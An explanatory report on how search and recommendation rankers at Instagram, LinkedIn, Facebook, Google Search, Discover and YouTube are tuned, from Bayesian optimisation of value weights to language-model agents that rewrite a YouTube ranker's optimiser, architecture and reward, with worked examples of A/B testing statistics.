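# Self-improving AI in search and recommendation: the systems in use and what they imply for safety

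## How a ranking system learns, and which parts of it can be changed automatically

A recommender system is software that picks the few items one person will see from a very large collection, such as the next videos on YouTube or the posts and advertisements on an Instagram page. Search engines do a similar job but also use a typed query. Both depend on a ranking model, or ranker, which scores each candidate item to determine the order on the screen. Companies train their rankers on records of what users did before. For a long time, engineers decided how to train them and towards what goal, with some help from automatic tuning. Some companies now give more of that work to software, and in the newest systems to agents, which are language models that plan, write code and use tools over many steps. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube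 whose agents rewrite the ranker's training method, structure and reward.

### From the collection to the screen

Instagram's Explore page is a useful example because Meta has published a fair amount about it. When a person opens the page, the system has to choose from billions of photos and videos while the person waits. Running the best available model on all of them would take far too much computing, so the system narrows them down in stages. *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026, reports that the first stage, candidate retrieval, fetches up to 1,500 items and that a light ranking model then cuts these to 100. Retrieval relies on methods that need little computing. One of them uses two neural networks, one for users and one for items, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training moves a user's list close to the lists of items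 that the user engaged with, so the system can retrieve candidates by finding the items whose lists are nearest to the user's.

A heavier model scores those hundred. For each one it predicts several things: how likely this person is to like the post, to save it, to watch more than 95% of it, or to press "Not Interested". The system needs a single number to sort by, and Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) gives the formula that produces it, which the company calls a value model:

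value = W_click × P(click) + W_like × P(like) − W_see-less × P(see less) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each W is a weight that sets how much the prediction counts. The system sorts posts by value, and a last step, re-ranking, may then change the order, for instance by removing or pushing down potentially harmful posts or by keeping one author from filling several places in a row. Advertising works in much the same way until the end, when an auction decides which advertisement appears. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) shows this for Meta.

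An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights W. Suppose that only two predictions count, a click and a long watch. Video A has a click probability of 0.10 and a long-watch probability of 0.02. Video B has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05. With both weights set to 1, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.11, so A comes first. Doubling the weight on long watches gives A a score of 0.10 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.14 and B a score of 0.06 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.16, so B comes first. (The order changes when the second weight passes 4/3.) The model's predictions stay the same, and users see a different video at the top only because a person or a program changed a weight.

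### How logs become labels

The system learns to predict these probabilities from logs. Each time it shows an item, the company records what the person did next. If someone watched a reel to the end but did not like it, that record becomes a training example with the label 1 for "watched more than 95%" and 0 for "liked". Training adjusts the numbers inside the neural network so that its predictions move towards the labels. Engineers also call these numbers weights. A network has thousands or billions of these model weights, while the formula above has only a few value weights, which training normally leaves unchanged.

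Labels can come from another model rather than directly from users. In the 2023 version of Explore, Meta trained the light ranker to predict which items the heavy ranker would place near the top, so that it approximated the heavy ranker with less compute.

A label can also cover more than the next click. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced YouTube's hand-designed scoring formula with a small neural network of roughly ten thousand parameters, and trained it on whole sequences of behaviour. Each training record lists the pages a user saw, the order of the videos on each page and the position the user clicked, with zero for no click. The label at any point in the sequence is the total reward from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The reward measures the user's satisfaction with what they watched, and the formula that calculates it from their behaviour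 is called the reward function.

The network estimates two quantities from such records. The first is the reward that follows when a user abandons the page, which need not be zero, since somebody who leaves the watch page may return through the home page. The second, called lift, is the extra reward that follows if the user clicks a particular video instead. The ranker then sorts videos by

p_click / (p_click + p_abandon) × lift

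where the two probabilities describe what the user does on reaching that video in the list.

Logs of this kind record reactions only to items that an earlier ranker showed. Wu and colleagues therefore have the system occasionally move a random candidate to the top, and they test new models on those cases, where the earlier ranker distorts the result less.

### Five layers that can change

Model weights change most often. As is ordinary in machine learning, training software adjusts them without human approval. It did so every hour on Explore in 2023, and it continuously updates YouTube's learned ranking function using logs from the past few days.

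Hyperparameters are settings that, unlike the weights, are not changed by training. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Wu and colleagues also count the value weights of a scoring formula as hyperparameters. Explore had hundreds of tunable settings, including the number of items that each retrieval method fetches. Engineers once chose such values by hand, but for years they have also used search programs, especially Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model of the results so far suggests the next values to try. On Explore, the engineers specified the settings to tune, the metric to raise and the limits on other metrics, and the program searched for suitable values. Meta says that this could take more than a month.

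Human engineers wrote most of the code that defines the model's structure, meaning which layers the network has and how they connect. At YouTube, a model definition runs to about a thousand lines, and a typical human change touches about ten of them, according to Wang and colleagues. Typing the change is a small part of the work. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), from Meta, reports that one cycle of research, implementation, training and testing takes days to weeks of a senior engineer's attention for each model, so a technique proven on one ranker reaches the others slowly and unevenly. Automatic searches for better structures existed before language models could write code, but they chose from a set of parts that people had specified.

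Human researchers also wrote the reward function. For YouTube, Wang and colleagues describe around a hundred signals and combinations to consider, including watch time, survey answers and measures of whether users return. Changing the reward, unlike changing the structure, also changes what the training error measures. A ranker that predicts only clicks will show a smaller training error than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. Comparing the two errors therefore can't be used to tell which ranker serves people better, so a person or program that edits the reward needs some measure outside it to judge the edit.

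The fifth layer is the process that proposes changes to the other four. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual form at large technology companies. Engineers, data scientists and product managers have an idea, build it, and test it on a small share of traffic for a week or two, and then a launch review decides whether everybody gets it. An agent can take over much of this routine without changing the routine itself. That matters for recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains also make it better at producing the next gains, because improving a video ranker does not in itself make it better at inventing rankers.

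### The inner loop and the outer loop

Wang and colleagues put the arrangement into two lines of mathematics. The first describes the inner loop, ordinary training:

θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ is the model weights, D is the logged data, and Φ is the configuration, which is everything that stays fixed during training, including the training method, the model's structure and the reward function. Training tries to minimise an error, L_proxy, called the proxy loss. It stands in for user satisfaction, which the company cares about but no one can write as a function for a training program to minimise. θ*(Φ) is the best set of weights that training can find with configuration Φ.

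The second line describes the outer loop, the process that changes how the ranker is built or trained:

Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M is the north star metric, the slow, live measure the company uses to make its final decision on a change. G stands for quantities that must stay within a limit C, such as the cost of training. The goal is to find the configuration within that limit whose trained ranker does best with real users.

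The model weights are θ. Hyperparameters, structure and reward are all parts of Φ. The fifth layer is whatever carries out the search in the second line, which can be a team of engineers, a Bayesian optimiser or an agent.

The outer search takes far more work than the inner one. In the inner loop, calculus shows which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and a full training run of the YouTube ranker takes hours. The outer loop has no such guide, so evaluating one value of Φ requires training a ranker with it and testing that ranker on users.

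### Measuring a change on live users

Companies usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, which gives the changed system to randomly chosen users and the old one to the rest. Because users are assigned at random, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the change. Companies have good reason to insist on such tests. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which draws on experience at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, reports that about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, and that in search engines the failure rate was 80–90%.

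A test gives an estimate with a margin of error. When YouTube first launched its learned ranking function, Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 0.21% in their satisfaction metric over the old formula, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. If the experiment were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect about 95% of the time. The gain is statistically significant by the usual convention because the whole interval is above zero, but the true gain could still be only about a fifth of the estimate. Gains this small are normal for a mature ranker, which is why tests need so many people.

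Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users in each group:

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² × ω / τ²

τ is the effect to detect, ω the variance of the metric from one user to the next, and z the threshold for significance (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test). The 0.84 buys an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. Take an invented subscription service where 90% of members stay each month, so that ω is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. To detect a rise of a tenth of a percentage point, the test needs about 1.1 million members per group. To detect half that rise it needs about 4.4 million, because the effect enters the formula squared.

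Adding users to a test does not remove the wait, however. Some outcomes take time to happen. A member who decides every 30 days whether to renew will not have decided by day three. People also react to a change because it is new, and that reaction wears off. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, found that tests typically last between three days and three months. On social media, a ranking change may take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Only severe failures show up quickly. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the first readings of critical metrics can arrive within minutes, soon enough to stop a disastrous test.

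Companies therefore rely on proxy metrics, quick stand-ins for the long-term result they want, which is called the north star. Across more than 300 experiments on a large recommender, Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics on how often each showed a clear effect and how closely it tracked the north star later on. Metrics that showed clear effects more often tended to track the north star less closely. The north star's own short-term value tracked the long-term result best but showed a clear effect least often. By combining metrics, they built proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and, by their account, consistently moved in the same direction. Chou proposes a weighted average of proxy and north star that gives the proxy less weight as the experiment grows.

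Other metrics, called guardrails, must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much a change improves the main goal. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) examines 1,296 experiments at Spotify, where the median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. Under the paper's rule, a change ships if at least one success metric clearly improves and every guardrail passes. People still influence the decision, and *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), also from Spotify, notes that they always bring in information from outside the test.

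A company can usually trust a short test, according to the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook once took a random group of users and switched off some of the ranking terms that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. An outer loop, human or automated, that relied on the one-month result and had no guardrail on quality would have kept the change.

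## Automatic tuning without language-model agents: LinkedIn, Facebook and Google Search

By 2018, LinkedIn and Facebook both had software that chose ranking settings and tested them on live users. Both companies used Bayesian optimisation, rather than a language model, to automate the part of the outer loop that consists of picking numbers. Google Search engineers instead kept most of the ranking formula under manual control, for reasons recorded in exhibits from an antitrust case.

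### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next trial

An engineer setting six numbers in a ranking system, with five possible values for each, has 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations to choose from, too many to test them all on users. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier tests to choose the few combinations worth testing. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) explain the method and how they adapted it for Facebook.

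The program begins with a batch of settings spread over the range the engineers allow. After these settings are A/B tested, it fits a statistical model to the results, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings produce similar results. For every untested setting, the model predicts a result, μ, with a standard deviation, σ, that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

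A formula then weighs the predicted gain against the uncertainty. A common one is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. For a metric that the company wants to raise, it is

EI = σ × [z × Φ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (μ − best result so far) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The program tests the setting with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

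In an invented example, the best setting so far raised a metric by 0.30%. For setting A the model predicts 0.32%, with σ = 0.02. For setting B it predicts 0.25%, with σ = 0.20. The expected improvement is about 0.022 for A and 0.057 for B, so the program tests B. B is probably worse than the current best, but its prediction is so uncertain that a large gain is still possible.

The program accounts for guardrails by multiplying a setting's expected improvement by the probability that the setting stays within each limit. If A has a 95% chance of staying within a guardrail and B only 30%, their scores become 0.021 and 0.017, so the program tries A first.

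Live tests make this harder because the best result so far is itself a measurement with an error. In ranking experiments at Facebook, the error was about as large as the effects the engineers wanted to find. A setting can then look best by luck and mislead the search. Letham and colleagues therefore have the program draw many sets of true values that could plausibly have produced the noisy results. For each set, it calculates the expected improvement as if the values were exact, and then it averages across the sets. A setting scores well only if it is expected to bring a gain under many of these sets.

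### LinkedIn's feed and notifications

LinkedIn's feed mixes posts from a member's connections with news, advertisements and job recommendations. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes how the company balanced three metrics: the share of feed sessions in which a member liked, commented on or shared something ("viral actions"), the share of all sessions in which the member was active on the feed, and the share in which the member applied for a recommended job. Two value weights in the scoring formula controlled the balance. The program had to raise viral actions without letting either other metric fall by more than 1%.

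LinkedIn's program chose its trials by Thompson sampling rather than expected improvement. A Gaussian process describes many curves that could relate the settings to the metric. The program draws one at random, with more plausible curves more likely to be drawn, and tests the setting at that curve's highest point. Over many draws, it tests each setting in proportion to the setting's estimated chance of being the best. LinkedIn's version also sometimes tested a random point from the whole range without using the model. In one illustrated run, the search was closing in on the wrong peak after fifteen trials. One more random trial began to shift it, and by the thirtieth trial it had settled on a different peak.

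Every hour, software calculated the metrics from members' recent activity, updated the model and stored a new set of candidate weights. When a member opened the feed, the system used the member's ID to assign one of the candidates, so different members saw feeds with different weights, but the order of posts didn't jump about each time a member reloaded the page. New weights went live without an engineer choosing them.

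Agarwal and colleagues compared a setting that the program found in 36 hours with the best that engineers found by hand in seven days. They report substantial gains in the metrics and say that the system "completely eliminated the laborious manual tuning", though these are LinkedIn's own results. The tuning was fast partly because all three metrics count things that members do within a session. The company valued viral actions because it believed they led to more visits and more revenue later, and an hourly loop cannot test that belief.

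LinkedIn soon used the same method elsewhere. *Rise of the Machines: Removing the Human-in-the-loop*, a talk by Gupta and Ouyang (2020), explains how the method set the threshold above which the company sends a notification. It tried to raise the number of visits while keeping clicks above one limit and the volume of notifications below another. LinkedIn also used it for advertising, the feed and the "People You May Know" feature. People still decided what to maximise, and engineers set the limits to tolerate a small drop.

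Two other LinkedIn engineers, Varela and Li (2020), describe tuning the weight on predicted clicks in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*. They wanted the value that would bring the most likes, comments and shares while keeping clicks at their existing level. They first tried 31 values in a narrow range and saw mostly noise, so they widened the range and cut the number of values to 15. The algorithm's second phase, which concentrates tests near the apparent best value, also failed. Clicks per feed visit could vary by 12% from one day to the next, which made the second phase's results inconsistent with the first's. The engineers dropped the second phase, but likes, comments and shares were still too noisy to use with the traffic they could spare.

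The engineers rescued the project by changing the quantity that the program optimised, which Bayesian optimisation cannot do for itself. A higher click weight brings more clicks but fewer likes, comments and shares, so the best permitted value must be the lowest one that keeps clicks at the old level. A program can find that value by measuring clicks alone. The final tool tests ten values on 5% of traffic over two days, whereas the manual process could take 10% of traffic over five days.

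Varela and Li also explain why LinkedIn had to keep retuning the same weight. The best value can shift with new input data, a new type of model, or even a simple retraining, because training includes random steps. Much of this tuning restores a balance that another change has upset. LinkedIn probably still needs to do it. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a new ranker whose predicted scores LinkedIn still combines by weights, and reports that the existing ranker trained every day on fresh data. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* reports that the company has also rebuilt an earlier stage, replacing several separate retrieval systems that each had their own optimisation logic.

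### Facebook's experiment with six settings

Letham and colleagues tuned the indexer, a part of the pipeline that comes before the ranker. It gathered items from various sources and selected which ones the ranking model would score. They tuned six settings, such as how many items to retrieve, to raise one metric while keeping a second above a minimum.

The first batch contained 31 configurations spread evenly over the allowed space. The two metrics conflicted strongly, so configurations that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The program used these results to propose three more configurations close to the limit on the second metric. One of the three stayed within the limit and improved on both the existing settings and everything in the first batch. The whole search covered six dimensions and used 34 live configurations.

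Letham and colleagues scale their results by the largest effect, so the size of the gain in ordinary units is not public, and they ran no other method on the same live problem. The evidence that this version of Bayesian optimisation beats others comes from four artificial problems, each repeated 100 times with simulated noise. It tied with another method on one and did best on the other three. The researchers say that Facebook had used the method for dozens of optimisations, and they report a second one in detail, on seven settings of the compiler that runs on the company's servers. Each test replayed recorded traffic and took several hours. They could run 100 configurations, and the best was the 83rd. Ranking systems can rarely be tested that many times, because each trial needs its own share of live users.

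Letham and colleagues describe automatic rules for choosing which configuration to launch at the end of such a search, but note that teams often prefer to choose by hand because the decision can have lasting effects and involves trade-offs between metrics. Facebook's program therefore automated less than LinkedIn's. It proposed settings and ran the tests, but people often chose which settings to launch.

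More recent research on the method has examined the delay between a change and its full effect. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) cites LinkedIn's paper and a work on optimising long-term outcomes through online experiments.

### What the search is allowed to choose from

Google Vizier, a service that Google built for its own engineers, offers this kind of search for any system with settings to tune. An engineer lists the settings, their permitted ranges and the metric, and the service suggests values to try. Neural architecture search extends the idea to the structure of a neural network. If researchers allow two, three or four layers, four possible widths and two ways of connecting the layers, the search has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 structures to choose from. It may find a better one than a person would have picked, but it cannot use a type of layer that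 is missing from the list. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgenticRecTune* that standard automatic tools work well on numbers within a predefined space but cannot adapt to a new context or work from a product goal written in ordinary language. They were promoting their own alternative, but Varela and Li's experience with the click weight supports the point.

### Google Search: signals that engineers can adjust

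Google's web search ranks pages by combining many signals, such as how well a page matches the query and how trustworthy it is. Much of what the public knows about these signals comes from United States v. Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) held Google liable in August 2024 for maintaining monopolies in search and search advertising, and issued findings on remedies in September 2025. Between those rulings, an expert named James Allan questioned two Google engineers in calls that lawyers also attended, and the notes of both calls became exhibits. The notes are summaries rather than sworn testimony, and the public versions have gaps where the court allowed redactions.

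According to *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), published by the U.S. Department of Justice, almost every signal is "hand-crafted", apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models. For most signals, engineers use regression to fit a curve to data from page content, users' clicks and human raters' scores, then work out the threshold at which the signal should start to count. In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint. People can plot, understand and adjust the resulting curve.

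According to the notes of the other call, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google combines over 100 raw signals into a smaller number of top-level signals, each a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. Each raw signal affects the ranking in only one direction, so a higher score on a favourable signal never hurts a page's ranking. During the call, Nayak searched for Allan's name and opened an internal debugging window that showed each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal.

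Clicks influence the ranking in more than one way. Navboost counts how often users clicked on each page for each query over the latest 13 months, broken down by location and type of device. Although it depends entirely on user behaviour, Nayak classed it as a traditional signal because it is a table of counts rather than a trained model. Topicality, the basic score for how well a page matches a query, combines links, the words on the page and clicks in a formula that engineers largely set by hand. RankEmbed is a neural network that Google trained on a sample from one month of search data. It matches queries with pages much as Instagram's retrieval matches users with items. It is fast and does well on common queries, but can do poorly on rare ones. Kim's short list of signals that are not hand-crafted omits it, although Nayak counted it among Google's main signals trained with language models.

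The exhibits give the span of the data, 13 months, but neither gives a retraining schedule or shows how often Google refreshes the table. Nayak said that Google's machine-learning models had been using progressively shorter periods of data, such as 90 or 60 days.

Kim's reason for hand-crafting was that engineers know what to fix when something breaks. By contrast, he said, Microsoft used machine learning to optimise complex functions and then found it hard to locate faults in them, a problem that deep learning had made worse. The notes of Nayak's call include a case where a quick correction mattered. The press reported that Google's top result for a query asking whether the Holocaust occurred was a page by a Holocaust denier, and Google changed its ranking to put reliable pages first. Kim also mentioned changing how a signal treats unusual cases after public criticism.

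Nayak described an early signal that compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Users click more on whatever is at the top, so the signal would have rewarded pages for their existing position and kept them there. An engineer noticed this and wrote a version that took position into account. If a program had been tuning the signal only to get more clicks, that goal would not have led it to make the correction. Nayak said Google also avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether users are satisfied.

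Google has tried to use language models while keeping its signals readable. Its engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts resembling the traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals improved results. A related system, eDeepRank, is meant to split signals from language models into components to make them more transparent. By January 2025, however, Google was reconsidering its whole search system, with a larger role for language models, so the balance Kim described may not last.

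These accounts call for caution because Google had an interest in stressing how much of its engineering work people had done by hand. The remedies trial concerned what data Google should share with competitors, and both sets of notes argue that competitors could use such data to copy years of that work. The other side stressed user data. Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice published from the remedies proceedings cite the court's 2024 opinion for the finding that access to user data improves quality. Both claims can be true, because engineers can fit a readable curve to data from millions of users.

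People outside Google also cannot inspect the signals. Near Media's *Court Chickens Out, Bigger Pie, Bottom Ad, EU Blinks* reports that the court ordered Google to share click data and the training data for RankEmbed. The court did not require details of algorithms, ranking signals or trained models, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google has objected even to sharing data from its index, partly because this might help spammers learn how some of its algorithms work, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*.

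Kim objected to models with so many learned parts that nobody can say which one caused a bad result. That objection does not apply to everything that software tunes. LinkedIn's program set two weights in a formula that engineers had written, and anyone with access could read them and change them back. A company could likewise let a program choose thresholds for Google's signal curves and still know where to look when a query went wrong. But it would no longer have an engineer looking at each curve who might notice, as in Nayak's example, that the signal measures the wrong thing.

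### AgenticRecTune: a language model in the tuner's place

Google has used a language model for this kind of tuning on Discover, its feed of recommended content, which is separate from web search. Wu, Chen and colleagues built the system, AgenticRecTune, which still adjusts settings within a given structure, unlike the YouTube agents that write new code. It covers the pipeline's pre-ranking (with a light model), main ranking and re-ranking stages. Some settings weight the predicted scores against each other, and others control how varied the final list is.

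Five agents, running mainly on Google's Gemini models, divide the work. The first reads a description of the settings, the goals, past results and advice from engineers, then proposes new configurations with a reason for each. The second discards weak proposals. The third writes the configuration files and prepares the A/B test, which a person must review before it starts. It also collects the results. The last two agents look for patterns in the results, store them as written rules for later rounds, and narrow the ranges that the first agent may search. For example, if a stronger penalty on similar items repeatedly lowers engagement, that becomes a rule. LinkedIn's program also narrowed its range in 2018, but it did not record lessons that could help with a different task.

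In live tests against the production settings, the chosen configurations raised two unnamed engagement metrics by 0.75% and 0.90% at the pre-ranking stage and by 0.62% and 0.19% at the ranking stage. At the re-ranking stage, they raised a measure of diversity by 3.43% and engagement by 0.21% and 0.29%. The paper describes the improvements as statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals. It also says the process no longer requires human effort, which is hard to reconcile with the mandatory review.

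Two comparisons suggest that the design of the agents matters. Without the second agent, the pre-ranking gains in engagement fell to 0.29% and 0.26%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, the diversity gain at re-ranking was 1.69%, about half the gain with Gemini 3 Pro. Each comparison uses only one reported result per version, and because the search depends partly on chance, a second run could produce different gains. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not report a test against Bayesian optimisation with the same number of live trials. Their results therefore show that the agents found better settings than those in production, but not whether a method from 2018 would have found them too. They also cite research in which language models did best when combined with classical methods.

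## YouTube: agents that rewrite the recommender's training method, structure and reward

Google has gone further at YouTube than on Discover. Wang and colleagues describe a system in which agents change the code that defines the ranker for recommended videos on YouTube's watch page. The agents train the changed versions and test the most promising ones on users. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on YouTube's learned ranking function. Like that function, the model that the agents modify estimates the long-term value of a ranking from what users do during a session.

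Wang and colleagues first posted the work in February 2026, and a revised version appeared at the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems that autumn. All five authors work at Google, and all the results are Google's own.

### A day in the system

Two agents share the work, both running mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offline agent proposes changes and tests them without users. It works in a daily cycle but runs every five minutes to do whatever is due: propose new candidates, start training jobs or database queries on the latest day's data, or score candidates whose results have come in. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the scored candidates, chooses which to test live, and ends tests that look unpromising.

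Wang and colleagues sometimes call these agents the inner and outer loops, which can be confusing because the two agents together form one outer loop. Both decide what to train and what to test, and neither does the ordinary training that adjusts the ranker's weights.

The agents share an experiment journal that records every configuration, its offline score and any live results. Software pastes the journal into each prompt, with the best offline scores at the top, so earlier results influence later proposals. Wang and colleagues do not describe retraining Gemini on these results.

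Two agents share the work because offline and live tests take such different amounts of time. Training a candidate takes hours, while a live test takes days or weeks, so the offline agent can try hundreds of ideas before the online agent has a result for one. But a good offline score may not predict how users will respond. When a candidate scores well offline and then does badly in a live test, the journal holds both results, so the offline agent can avoid similar ideas.

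Each prompt first describes the model as "a brilliant and innovative machine learning scientist" with expertise in one part of the ranker, then gives the task, the current configuration, the journal and an example proposal. The offline agent must return a short explanation and the change itself, not a complete configuration file. When asked for a complete file, the model often made syntax errors or left out settings that it should have kept.

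By default, the offline agent also proposed changes that were too small. It might propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, which a conventional tuning program could do just as well. The engineers therefore used the prompt to require a set number of proposals for each of exploration, exploitation and innovation.

### Three roles and their tools

The engineers split the offline agent into three roles, which Wang and colleagues call personas. Each role sees only one component of the ranker and has the tools for it. The engineers did this because an agent that saw the whole codebase was distracted by irrelevant material, and began to make things up once its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes).

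The optimiser role works on the training method. An optimiser is the rule that uses the error on each batch of examples to adjust the model weights. The role can replace this rule or change its settings, such as the number of examples in a batch. Its tool, compute_loss, measures how well a trained candidate predicts held-out data. The labels are the same for every candidate, so the system can sort candidates by loss.

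The architecture role edits the neural network's structure and uses the same tool. Unlike older structure searches, which choose from a predefined list of components, it can write new ones.

The reward role edits the formula that produces the training labels. It can't rank its candidates by loss, because a new reward changes what the loss measures. Instead it queries YouTube's logs with a tool called run_sql_query. It first looks for relationships in the data, for instance that videos people share also have higher watch time. It then drafts a reward and checks whether it correlates with behaviour the company considers desirable, such as watching a video for a long time.

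A correlation like this is weak evidence that a reward is a good one. Suppose people share long documentaries more often than short clips. Shared videos would then have a higher average watch time even if sharing had nothing to do with how much anyone liked them, and a ranker rewarded for shares might just show more documentaries. Logs alone can't settle whether the reward is a good one, and a live test can show only how it affects the metrics the company measures.

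All three roles follow the same steps. The model forms a hypothesis, such as Wang and colleagues' example that the ranker has learned to favour clickbait, so the reward should penalise very short views. It then turns the hypothesis into code. Under a further prompt, the model acts as a reviewer and fixes any syntax errors before the agent calls the tool that scores the candidate.

### From the queue to live users

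A candidate that does well offline enters a queue, the first of five phases that the online agent manages. Engineers can add their own candidates to the queue, and the system treats these like any others. It normally takes candidates in order of arrival, but an engineer can move one to the front.

The system then validates the configuration by checking that it compiles, that there is enough data to train on, and that the model has not drifted too far from a baseline. Only candidates that pass are trained, which saves compute. The agent then waits until the finished weights are available on the servers that answer users' requests.

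In the live phase, the agent requests enough traffic from YouTube's experiment server to give a statistically useful result. It monitors the metrics throughout and can abort the test if one crosses a threshold. When the test finishes, the agent records the final metrics in the journal, which completes the fifth phase.

Wang and colleagues say the system can "deploy" changes autonomously, but none of its five phases is a release to all users. The last phase ends with an entry in the journal, and an engineer reviews the metrics.

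### What the agents changed

The table gives the results that Wang and colleagues report from live tests. The surface-level metric covers the part of YouTube where the ranker runs, and the YouTube-level metric covers the whole site. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad to RMSprop | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
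| Training four times faster | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Gated path | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| Refined activation in the gated path | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| New reward | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

The two changes that sped up training and the refined activation did not produce significant results for YouTube as a whole. The significant results are small, and the true effects could be smaller. The new reward's gain of 0.03% is significant only if the margin of error is below 0.03 percentage points, so the interval around it could run from barely above zero to nearly 0.06%.

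**The optimiser.** Adagrad and RMSprop are both standard rules for adjusting weights. Each one divides the latest gradient g, which gives the direction and steepness of the error, by a measure of how large past gradients have been. For a single weight, with learning rate η, the size of the step is

Adagrad: η × g / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_t²)

RMSprop: η × g / √v, where v = ρ × (previous v) + (1 − ρ) × g²

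Adagrad's sum can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking. If every gradient had size 1, the 10,000th step would be a hundredth of the first. RMSprop gradually reduces the weight of old gradients at a rate set by ρ, and in the same example its steps would settle at about η. Steps that don't keep shrinking might suit a ranker that must adapt to new videos and changing tastes, although Wang and colleagues did not test why the switch helped. The version the agent chose also has momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

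This was a useful discovery but not a new idea. Wang and colleagues say the optimiser had not been changed because tuning it took too much engineering time, so the agent's choice was compared with a setting that people had mostly left alone. A conventional search that included both optimisers could have tried the same switch, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with one.

**Training speed.** By adjusting the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the optimiser's settings, the agent cut training time to a quarter and later halved it again. Training became eight times faster, so the offline agent could try more candidates. These changes were meant to save time without making recommendations worse, so they didn't need to produce a significant gain, and they didn't. But that result doesn't show that recommendations got no worse, which would require the whole confidence interval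 to lie above the largest loss the company would accept.

**The gated path.** The architecture role considered hundreds of structures. They included attention, which lets a network weigh parts of its input against each other, and mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each input. The best proposal was simpler. Smaller networks inside the ranker produce the query embedding, the list of numbers that describes what is being asked of the recommender. The agent added a gate to it, so that each number a becomes

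a × σ(b), where σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

The network computes b from its input. With a = 2, the output is about 1.9 when b = 3, so a passes almost unchanged, and about 0.1 when b = −3. This lets the network learn to ignore parts of its input when they don't help. Wang and colleagues note that the design resembles gated linear units, an established component, and count its gains among the most robust of the deployment.

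In a later round the agent replaced σ with another standard function, GELU, and added layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread. The metric rose by 0.12% on the surface itself, but the estimate for YouTube as a whole was slightly below zero and not significant. The site-wide effect may have been too small to detect, or people may have spent more time with this ranker's recommendations and less elsewhere on YouTube. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

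The new reward formula adds three terms, which measure whether the user is actively engaging with the site, the user's affinity for the channel, and the video's quality. Wang and colleagues don't define these terms or give their weights. They present the new reward as the clearest sign that agents can do what numerical tuning can't, and they conclude that the most valuable changes to a mature system are changes to structure and meaning.

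The paper's table supports that only in part. A tuning program like LinkedIn's could not have written a new reward term, so these agents can change things that earlier software could not. But the new reward gained only half as much as the switch to RMSprop across YouTube as a whole, and about the same on the one surface where the recommender runs. The gated path did slightly better than the switch to RMSprop, and only on that surface.

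Wang and colleagues also ran the two agents on another YouTube surface, where the ranker had different input features, training data and configuration. They report that the agents produced valid proposals within the first few rounds and raised the north star metrics there too. This makes it less likely that the first results depended on something specific to the watch page. Both surfaces belong to the same company, though, and share its experiment servers and engineers, so a company without these might find the system harder to set up.

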